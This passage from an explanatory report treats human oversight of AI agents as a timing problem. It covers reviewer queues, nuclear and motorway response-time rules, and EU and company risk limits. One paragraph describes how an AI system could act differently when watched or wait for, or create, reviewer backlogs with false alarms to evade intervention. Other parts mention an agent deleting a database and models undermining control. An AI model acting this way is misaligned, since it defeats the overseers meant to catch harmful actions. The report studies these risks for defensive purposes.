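| Paying a fraudster | Ten minutes | 12 | 10% | 40% | $50,000 | $276,000 |
| Deleting the accounts and all backups | Nine seconds | 0.02 | 10% | 100% | $20 million | $400,000 |

Deletion accounts for the largest loss, although the company expects it only once in 50 years. Its frequency is the figure the company knows least about. If deletion happens once in 500 years, the average loss from it falls to $40,000 and fraud becomes the largest source of loss. The company should therefore calculate the result for both frequencies.

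Backups that the agents cannot delete might cut the damage from deletion to $200,000 and the average annual loss to $4,000. Closer supervision would not reduce this loss, because nobody can react in nine seconds. For fraud, the company could hold payments to new recipients for a day. If this lowered *L* from 40% to 2%, the average loss would fall from $276,000 to about $71,000.

Such comparisons are more reliable than the totals. If the company has guessed the number of fraud attempts wrongly, both fraud figures are wrong by the same factor, but the delay still removes about three-quarters of the loss. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, similarly considered their own figures adequate for judging the relative merits of designs and for rough comparisons between plants. In their method, analysts estimate how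 likely each error is, how likely it is to go undetected or uncorrected, and what it would lead to, then suggest changes to the system and repeat the analysis.

The estimate should also include the harm that supervision causes. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, good oversight reduces both the risks from AI and the risks that human intervention introduces. If employees cancel 2,000 good payments a year at a cost of $10 each, they add $20,000 to the company's annual losses.

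### Measuring detection and delay

Some of these figures can be measured directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes studying the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, and the chance that they then intervene successfully.

The payment company could measure both with drills, planting harmless imitations of dangerous payments among the agents' normal work without warning the employees. It would record which ones they noticed and when each payment stopped. If the employees missed 20 of 200 imitations, the best estimate of *m* would be 10%, with a likely range of about 7% to 15%. Real mistakes may be harder to spot, like the coding agent's silent defects, most of which the programmers missed.

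Records of failed runs are a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems detect errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An agent or a checking tool had flagged something wrong in 31% of them. The share of all errors detected could be higher, because a run in which an agent caught and corrected its error would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. Suppose 1,000 runs each contain one error, and the system flags 600 of the errors and corrects 500 of those. If only the runs with uncorrected errors fail, the system will have flagged errors in 100 of the 500 failed runs, or 20%, although it detected 60% of all errors.

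In the failed runs, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through, long before it became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. A monitor that read this evidence could warn people earlier, which would lengthen the harm window without slowing the agents. But an earlier warning helps only if someone corrects the error, and none of the responses in the 95 runs corrected it.

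### Time-reliability curves

*L* can be hard to estimate when people first have to understand an unfamiliar problem. Nuclear engineers use a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance that a control-room crew has still not correctly diagnosed a fault after a certain time. The best-known curve belongs to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. The final edition, published in 1983, gives these median values:

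| Minutes since the crew noticed something abnormal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | Certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 |

The curve measures time from when the crew notices that something is wrong, so an analyst has to add the time it takes to notice and to act. Suppose a crew notices a fault at once and has 40 minutes before the damage becomes irreversible. If the repair takes ten minutes, the crew has 30 minutes for the diagnosis, and its chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. If the repair takes 20 minutes, the chance rises to 1 in 100. The steep early part of the curve helps explain why some countries want plants to need no action from operators for the first 30 minutes.

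These figures are less precise than they look. At 30 minutes, the handbook's range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Bell and Swain explain in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983) that such ranges come from subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. They also acknowledge that little information existed about errors of interpretation and decision-making, the errors that matter most in a diagnosis.

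Jung, Kim and Park (2024) report in *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* that analysts still widely use the THERP curve, which was based on expert judgement more than four decades ago. They re-estimated the relationship between time and diagnosis error for plants with modern control-room displays. In *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, Jung (2024) also used simulator data to study how long crews take to diagnose unexpected events and what errors they make.

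An earlier update shows that judgement is difficult to replace with data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, analysed how licensed crews performed on 18 diagnosis tasks in simulators with digital control rooms. They then updated the THERP curve with these results, using a statistical method that adjusts an existing estimate as evidence comes in. The estimated chance of failure after 20 minutes rose from 1% to about 2.3%, but the curve hardly changed for tasks with more than 30 minutes available.

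The crews' results varied far more than the curve suggests. With four minutes available, all seven crews failed one task and all seven succeeded at another. With 100 minutes available, no crew failed one task, but all nine crews failed another. The updated curve still gives about a 7 in 100,000 chance of failure at 100 minutes. Kim and colleagues adjusted the results for conditions such as stress, training and teamwork, so the curve describes a crew without unusual disadvantages. But if all of a plant's crews fail a particular drill, the manager should give that result more weight than the curve.

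Simulators also cannot test the lowest probabilities of failure. When none of 14 crews failed a task, Kim and colleagues estimated the chance of failure at 4.8%, the value at which there is a 50% chance that no crew fails. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 10,000 trials to expect a single failure. Estimates of the lowest probabilities therefore still depend mainly on judgement.

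The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a method called IDHEAS, which models uncertainty about timing and aims to make different analysts' results more consistent. For AI agents, the older curve's general approach is more useful than its values. A company could time its own staff on realistic faults and draw a curve for each kind of fault. It should not borrow the nuclear figures, because nuclear crews have special training and written emergency procedures, and because some AI harm windows close within seconds.

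### A queue with one reviewer

The nuclear curve describes a crew dealing with one fault. Someone who supervises AI agents may face a steady stream of alerts, so an alert about a dangerous action can wait in a queue while she deals with alerts about harmless ones.

Suppose one reviewer handles 60 alerts an hour on average, and a dangerous action has a harm window of five minutes. The agents keep working while she reviews. Alerts arrive at random, and her review times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most reviews are short but a few take much longer. Queueing theory then gives the chance that the wait and the review together take more than five minutes:

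*L* = exp(−(60 − *a*)/12)

Here *a* is the number of alerts an hour, and 12 appears because five minutes is one-twelfth of an hour. The last column of the table assumes that another 10% of dangerous actions never trigger an alert:

| Alerts an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear an alert | Chance of being too late | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 8% | 17% |
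| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 43% | 49% |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes | 85% | 86% |

At 50 alerts an hour, the reviewer still has spare time on average, yet she is too late for almost half of the dangerous actions she sees. This is because alerts sometimes arrive close together, and a busy reviewer takes a long time to catch up. A manager who checks only whether staff can handle the average workload would miss the problem.

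At 50 alerts an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would reduce the chance of being too late from 43% to about 1%, and the total chance of failure from 49% to 11%. Adding more reviewers could not reduce the total below 10%, because 10% of dangerous actions never enter the queue. To go lower, the company has to improve detection or make the actions impossible.

Better detection can increase the risk of failure if it produces too many alerts. Suppose the company starts with one reviewer and 30 alerts an hour, then makes its monitoring software more sensitive. The software now misses only 5% of dangerous actions but sends 50 alerts an hour, most of the extra ones harmless. The total chance of failure rises from 17% to 46% because the reviewer falls behind.

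Sorting the alerts may be cheaper than hiring. If software marks ten of the 50 alerts each hour as urgent, and the reviewer drops everything else to handle them, she will be too late for less than 2% of them. But if the software fails to mark an alert about a dangerous action as urgent, that alert will wait longer than before, so the company needs to test the sorting as carefully as the detection.

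### What the method misses

The queue model assumes that alerts are unrelated, but one cause can trigger many failures. If a faulty update makes 20 agents attempt dangerous payments at the same moment, a reviewer who handles one alert a minute will stop about five of them within five minutes. The other 15 will go through, even if she had no other alerts to review that morning.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the payment company runs two monitoring programs, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But if both use the same AI model, they may miss the same actions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, worked on the part of THERP that deals with such links between human actions. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the high level,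 a person who would otherwise fail a task with probability *N* fails it with probability (1 + *N*)/2 after failing a related task. If the same formula held for the two programs, the second would miss 55% of the dangerous actions that the first missed, so both would miss 5.5% of the total instead of 1%.

A tired reviewer works more slowly and overlooks more. If her speed falls from 60 reviews an hour to 52 in the queue with 50 alerts an hour, her chance of being too late rises from 43% to 85%. A daily average would hide this increase if she slows down mainly at the end of a long shift. The company should therefore run drills at different times of day, including during the night shift.

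The estimate can also be wrong if an AI system behaves differently when people are watching. If a model attempts a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks during testing but once in 1,000 in real use, the estimate will be ten times too low even if every later step of the calculation is right. A system trying to avoid intervention could also act when the reviewer is busy. With 30 alerts an hour, the reviewer is too late for only 8% of dangerous actions that arrive at random, but for about 99% of those that arrive when she already has ten alerts to clear. Such a backlog is rare, but the system could wait for one or create one by triggering false alarms.

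Rare catastrophes can also make the average annual loss misleading. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $10 billion adds $10 million to the average, but ten years of records have a 99% chance of containing no example of it. Losing $10 million every year would add the same amount to the average. A large company could survive those yearly losses but go bankrupt after the disaster, so it should estimate the chance of ruin separately.

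Competition can make an accurate estimate out of date. Suppose the payment company starts with 30 alerts an hour, and pressure from rivals leads it to give its agents 10% more work each quarter without hiring another reviewer. After seven quarters, the reviewer faces more than 58 alerts an hour, and her chance of being too late has risen from 8% to 88%. Rivals could also push the company to send payments faster. If that shortens the harm window from five minutes to two, her chance of being too late at 30 alerts an hour rises to 37%.

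*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "control lag" for when important changes to a system arrive faster than people can assess and respond to them. If the payment company updates its agents every month but needs three months to repeat its drills, its risk estimate always describes an older version. The company could postpone each update until it has finished the drills, or set limits strict enough to cover the new version as well. Both options would slow the company down, and it competes on speed.

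### Tracing failures and asking experts

Nobody can run drills for a disaster on the scale of a whole society, or count past cases of one. Two works from 2026 take different approaches to this problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October) traces how a catastrophe could happen without estimating its probability, while a survey of experts published in June gives probabilities but much less detail about causes.

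Engineers often look for weaknesses with a procedure called Failure Modes and Effects Analysis. They list the ways each part could fail and usually rate every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three ratings to get a score, which they use to decide what to fix first. The score can mislead because very different failures can score the same. A failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 6 for detection scores 60, and so does one rated 2, 6 and 5, although the first might kill someone and the second might only cause a nuisance.

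*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* borrows the idea of tracing failures but assigns no such ratings. It follows a possible disaster from the first error, through its spread and the failure of safeguards, to the failure of recovery, and requires separate evidence for each stage. This guards against the common mistake of treating proof that an AI system can cause serious damage as proof that people could never recover from it.

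The analysis also shows how the probabilities would fit together if anyone had them. It divides the risk of a permanent disaster, such as extinction or a lasting loss of human control, into two parts:

*P*(permanent disaster) = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that affects all of civilisation, *Q* the chance of avoiding permanent loss if one occurs, and *r* the chance of permanent loss without such a catastrophe. Suppose *p* is 2%, *Q* is 95% and *r* is 0.3%. The catastrophe then adds 0.1% to the risk of permanent loss, for a total of 0.4%, so an analyst who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss three-quarters of the risk. A race to delegate could belong in *r*, since people could gradually lose control without any single disaster.

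Safeguards can change *p* and *Q* together. Suppose a new safeguard halves *p* to 1%, mainly by preventing catastrophes from which people would have recovered. The remaining ones are harder to recover from on average, so *Q* might fall to 92%. The catastrophe's contribution still falls from 0.1% to 0.08%, even though the lower *Q* looks like a loss of resilience. Anyone comparing safeguards should therefore look at the total.

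*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

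Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they had relevant knowledge of. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

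Of the 272 experts, 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics", one of the 24 risks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6% without new safeguards and about 7% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% figure, 12.0% to 21.6%, shows how much the average might change with a different selection of similar experts. It doesn't measure how accurate their estimates are.

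This figure covers competitive dynamics, which Saeri and colleagues defined as developers or states racing to build and use AI, with a growing risk that they release unsafe systems. It does not give the chance that people will lose a race against AI systems. The race to delegate is closer to another of their 24 risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people handing key decisions to AI. Timing races could contribute to several of the risks, but the percentages can't be added together because the same catastrophe could be counted more than once.

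The average combines the views of experts who, their written comments suggest, had different things in mind. One compared AI companies to car and chemical firms that sell products they expect to cause harm. Another blamed competition for chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, and linked this to suicides. A third thought that developers could easily calm the race by forming a shared insurance company that would set minimum safety standards, but was less sure about competition between countries.

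The word "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would meet the $100 billion threshold, even if society as a whole did well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They also described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies when they gave the lower figure.

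The experts may also overestimate the danger. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than others do, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are for far worse disasters, such as 800 million deaths, so comparing the two sets of figures cannot show which group is right.

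The survey is most useful for deciding which risks to examine first. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity among the 24 risks, and the experts expected practical safeguards to more than halve the chance that they cause a catastrophe. A company or government could then trace particular failures to learn which safeguards might reduce that chance, and measure detection and delay wherever it can run a drill.

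### Putting a probability on a first-move race

The risk of a first-move race is much harder to estimate than that of a timing race. Humans and an AI system have never fought one, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The nuclear methods offer little help, because each side in a first-move race is trying to defeat the other's safeguards. Bell and Swain assume that everyone at the plant is trying to act in the plant's best interests, and they leave out sabotage.

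An analyst could instead break the race down into conditions. An AI system would need goals that conflict with people's, the ability to plan against them, and enough power to have a realistic chance of winning. The two sides would also have to be unable to make a bargain that both could trust. Suppose the analyst gives each of these four conditions a probability between 10% and 50%, assuming the previous ones hold. Multiplying the four gives between 0.01% and about 6%. The highest figure is 625 times the lowest, and the calculation doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

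Knowing the conditions exactly might not be enough to estimate the risk. If the conflict is a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Unlike an earthquake forecast, a published estimate could change the risk by changing those expectations. If a government announced that an attack by an AI system was likely, the government would have more reason to strike first, and a system that learned of the announcement would have more reason to do the same.

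It may be easier to judge whether striking first would benefit the attacker. In the earlier bargaining example, it does so only if it gives the attacker more than a 60% chance of winning. An analyst may be confident that a system's chance is far below this without knowing whether it is 1% or 10%. Analysts would need to review this judgment regularly, because the system could become stronger and both sides might misjudge their chances.

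The estimate can also be close to zero if evidence shows that one of the four conditions is missing, for example that a system keeps no goals from one task to the next. If all four conditions hold, a first-move race is possible, but the chance that it starts still depends on what each side believes about the other. Nobody yet has a tested way to measure those beliefs in an AI system.

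## Limits already set by regulators, companies and states

Estimating a risk does not determine how much of it to allow. For some timing races, regulators have set a minimum time that people must have to respond before anyone may rely on them to do so. Laws and policies on AI mostly describe the human control they require without specifying how much time people must have.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

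The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in the UK, expects a plant's safety systems to keep it safe for about 30 minutes without help from its operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, adds that if a fault develops faster than that, the safety systems should start automatically.

The 30 minutes begin when the control room shows that the plant needs a safety system. Suppose this happens at 12:00, and a backup pump must be running by 12:45. Even if the company's analysis shows that the operators would be ready to act by 12:12, its safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe) cannot assume that they start before 12:30. If starting the pump takes ten minutes, they finish at 12:40, with five minutes to spare. If they would not be ready until 12:40, they would finish too late, at 12:50, and the company would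 have to change the design, perhaps by making the pump start automatically.

ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ between plants and faults. The figure is a design rule meant to make companies build automatic systems large enough to handle a fault without help from operators.

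Operators may still act sooner to start a safety system or try to repair one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing fault.

The guide also allows exceptions. A crane driver can react to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load and the right response is always to stop. Companies with simple facilities and few possible faults can argue that the rule has little value for them. For accidents more severe than the plant was designed for, analysts use their best estimate of the operators' response, though ONR wants inspectors to treat claims of fast action with considerable caution.

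The 30-minute rule is guidance, not law, but a plant's licence legally requires suitable and sufficient safety mechanisms, and inspectors use the guidance to judge whether a company has them. ONR expects new plants to meet the rule so far as is reasonably practicable, which is also the test for whether a risk is tolerable. A company whose existing plant relies on faster human action has to show why automation would not be reasonably practicable.

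### The American approach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a similar rule but did not adopt it. Its *Item B-17* describes a proposal, first raised in 1978, for a time criterion for deciding which operator actions plants had to automate. Staff assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, automating an early action would make failure 100 times less likely.

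The NRC estimated the total cost at $72 million for 143 plants and gave the proposal medium priority. In 2000, its staff recommended closing the issue without new requirements. They had concluded that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and safety studies of each plant had dealt with the concern.

The nuclear industry has its own standard for manual actions, the American Nuclear Society's ANS-58.8, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). It sets criteria and methods for calculating how much time these actions require, validating the result and documenting it. It covers time-limited actions that a plant relies on in the accidents it was built to withstand, or that form part of the basis for its licence. The standard is not law in itself, but it becomes binding if a regulator or a licence adopts it.

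### Ten seconds on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The driver may be using the car's screen for something else, so the system must request a handover when it meets a situation it cannot handle. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

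At 130 km/h, a car that does not slow down travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. The regulation's target is then to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car needs another nine seconds and about 160 metres to stop. The driver can take back control at any point before the car stops.

The car does not have to wait ten seconds if it has a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself, because a request to the driver would come too late. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds.

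The system must also check that the driver can take over. It requests a handover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It gives a warning unless it has detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds.

These requirements are binding because a manufacturer must meet them to get a system approved under the regulation. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

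The thirty-minute rule for reactors and the ten-second rule for cars both follow the principle that protection must be automatic if people cannot respond in time. Market circuit breakers follow it too. The car rule also covers a driver who never responds, in which case the car stops. The principle is easier to apply to cars and reactors than to systems that cannot safely stop, because a stopped car and a shut-down reactor are both fairly safe.

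### What the EU bans as an unacceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those at the top level, "unacceptable risk". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, lists nine banned practices. Four involve identifying or classifying people:

- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
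- recognising emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- identifying people remotely in public in real time for law enforcement

The other five are harmful manipulation, harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Several of these bans have conditions or exceptions. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

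None of the nine practices the Act bans concerns a race between humans and AI systems. The Act does not ban an agent for acting too fast for anyone to stop it, or a system for being powerful enough to gain by attacking first. It also does not stop companies from dismissing human reviewers because their rivals have done so. An agent that did one of the nine things could still break the law, whatever its speed.

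The next level, "high risk", is more relevant to timing races because it brings a duty of human oversight. In July 2026, the EU postponed that duty and the others for high-risk systems through an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 |
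| Main duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Ban on generating non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

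The amending law gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late, which made the rules harder to follow than lawmakers had expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have mainly bought time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would not want the EU to solve the problem with stricter duties.

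Some of the changes are permanent. An AI system that is part of a regulated product now counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to automate work or make it more efficient does not count, so fewer systems may fall under the oversight duty. The amending law also weakens the duty to train staff, since organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

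### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

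The article sets no time limit in seconds or minutes, and the measures depend on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. A stop button that takes two minutes to find could be acceptable for a program that ranks job applicants overnight but not for one that controls a power supply. In general, the article allows a human on the loop. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

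Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a gap between the duties of companies that supply such systems and the duties of those that use them. Suppliers must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the user to carry out. Users must assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. But on the paper's reading, the Act does not clearly require users to carry out the measures the supplier specifies. If a supplier recommends two reviewers per shift, a customer under pressure from rivals might therefore employ only one.

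Many agents fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that writes and installs code generally is not. An agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered the coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds, even if the article had already applied.

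### Agents that take irreversible actions

Nannini and colleagues argue that checking a high-risk agent's record afterwards may not be enough. If an agent can send emails to outsiders, transfer money, change a live database or install code, its supplier has to assess what happens when such an action cannot be reversed. If the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable, people must be able to intervene while the agent is working. To allow this, they suggest confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, and limits on automation that the customer can adjust.

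This duty depends on the risk and does not cover every irreversible action. An interview invitation with the wrong time cannot be unsent, but a second email can correct it. Rejections sent to 500 applicants by mistake may do more harm, because some may accept other jobs before anyone notices.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that an agent waiting for confirmation hold back only the steps that depend on the answer. A recruitment agent waiting for permission to send rejections could keep arranging interviews for other candidates. Oversight would then cause less delay, so companies would have less reason to remove it.

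Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful that Article 14 can work for agents. They point out that someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. Article 14 also assumes that people can follow what the system is doing in real time.

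These objections are strong against relying on a stop button but weaker against requiring confirmation beforehand, because that does not depend on a fast supervisor or on predicting why an agent might make a mistake. Some triggers can also be simple, such as the $2 million limit that Knight Capital could have used to halt its trading program.

Guidance in Asia is more specific than Article 14 about when people should step in. A framework from Singapore's digital regulator, as described by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends human approval at important points and gives four triggers: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. In a related case study, the regulator recommends keeping kill switches and other critical safeguards where the agent cannot tamper with them. A Chinese standards committee's framework calls for "circuit breakers"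 and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. Neither framework is a law with penalties of its own.

### Company thresholds and the EU code of practice

AI developers usually define unacceptable risk by what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI committed not to release one without sufficient safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and would need safeguards even during development. Severe harm meant death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

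Under one of these thresholds, a model would be Critical if it sped up AI research so much that, for several months, a new generation of models took only a fifth as long to produce as in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. The threshold measures how quickly AI improves, so it is relevant to sudden shifts in power between humans and AI systems, but it does not measure whether a supervisor could stop a particular action in time.

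The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it can reason and act stealthily enough that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This threshold is close to one of the conditions for a first-move race, though a model able to undermine control would not necessarily gain by doing so.

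These frameworks are company policies, so companies can rewrite them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its own (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases like those used in the nuclear industry, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

None of the thresholds described here sets a maximum intervention time. OpenAI's 35-second halt and its half-hour targets for alerting staff and pausing work come closest, but they govern how the company responds to an incident, not which models it may build.

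Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. Each developer sets its own limit and must justify it to the EU's AI Office. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

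Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code offers little concrete guidance on preventing loss of control and does not discuss emergency stops for agents. It does require developers to report serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved in one, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. These reports could help protect people from later incidents, but the deadlines do not require anyone to stop an agent within a certain time.

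The code is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 developers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused. Developers that do not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in some other way.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so limits on them depend mainly on states' own policies and on international law. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans weapons that select and attack targets without further human action nor requires a person to approve each attack.

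Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces use it. Tests must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions. The weapon should also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask for further instructions.

The directive exempts some supervised weapons from the senior review, including those that defend staffed bases and crewed ships against sudden or very large attacks. The principle is the same as in the nuclear and motoring rules, since an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Operators must still be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In effect, the intervention time must be shorter than the harm window, but the directive gives no figure for either. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how hard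 this can be, even with a crew on duty.

The directive binds the US military but is not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can change it. The directive also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so this safeguard is weakest during an intense race with an adversary.

### What the United States and China said

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

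US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

Without a text, neither side can point to a specific promise the other has broken. The wording Bessent gave would also permit a human review of any length. The two governments do have a way to discuss such questions. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

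### A proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set a much stricter limit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

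Such a ban would most directly affect first-move races, since it aims to stop anyone from building a system strong enough to win one. It would do less about timing races, because the agents that delete files or break into other companies' systems are already in use and are not superintelligent. Its effect on timing races depends on the precursor traits. In November 2026, the magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would also cover existing systems.

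Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

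## Which limits on risk can be defended

The rules now in force reflect different ideas about what makes a risk acceptable. A limit can require an AI system to do less harm than people, keep the yearly risk below a fixed number, guarantee people enough time to check the system's decisions, reserve some decisions for people, or require the consent of those at risk. Regulators can combine these limits, but the limits sometimes lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

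### Less harm than people cause

An imperfect machine can still prevent many injuries if it replaces people who make more mistakes, and a regulator who insisted on perfection would block that benefit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided over 271.3 million miles. There were also 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so people outside the cars benefited too.

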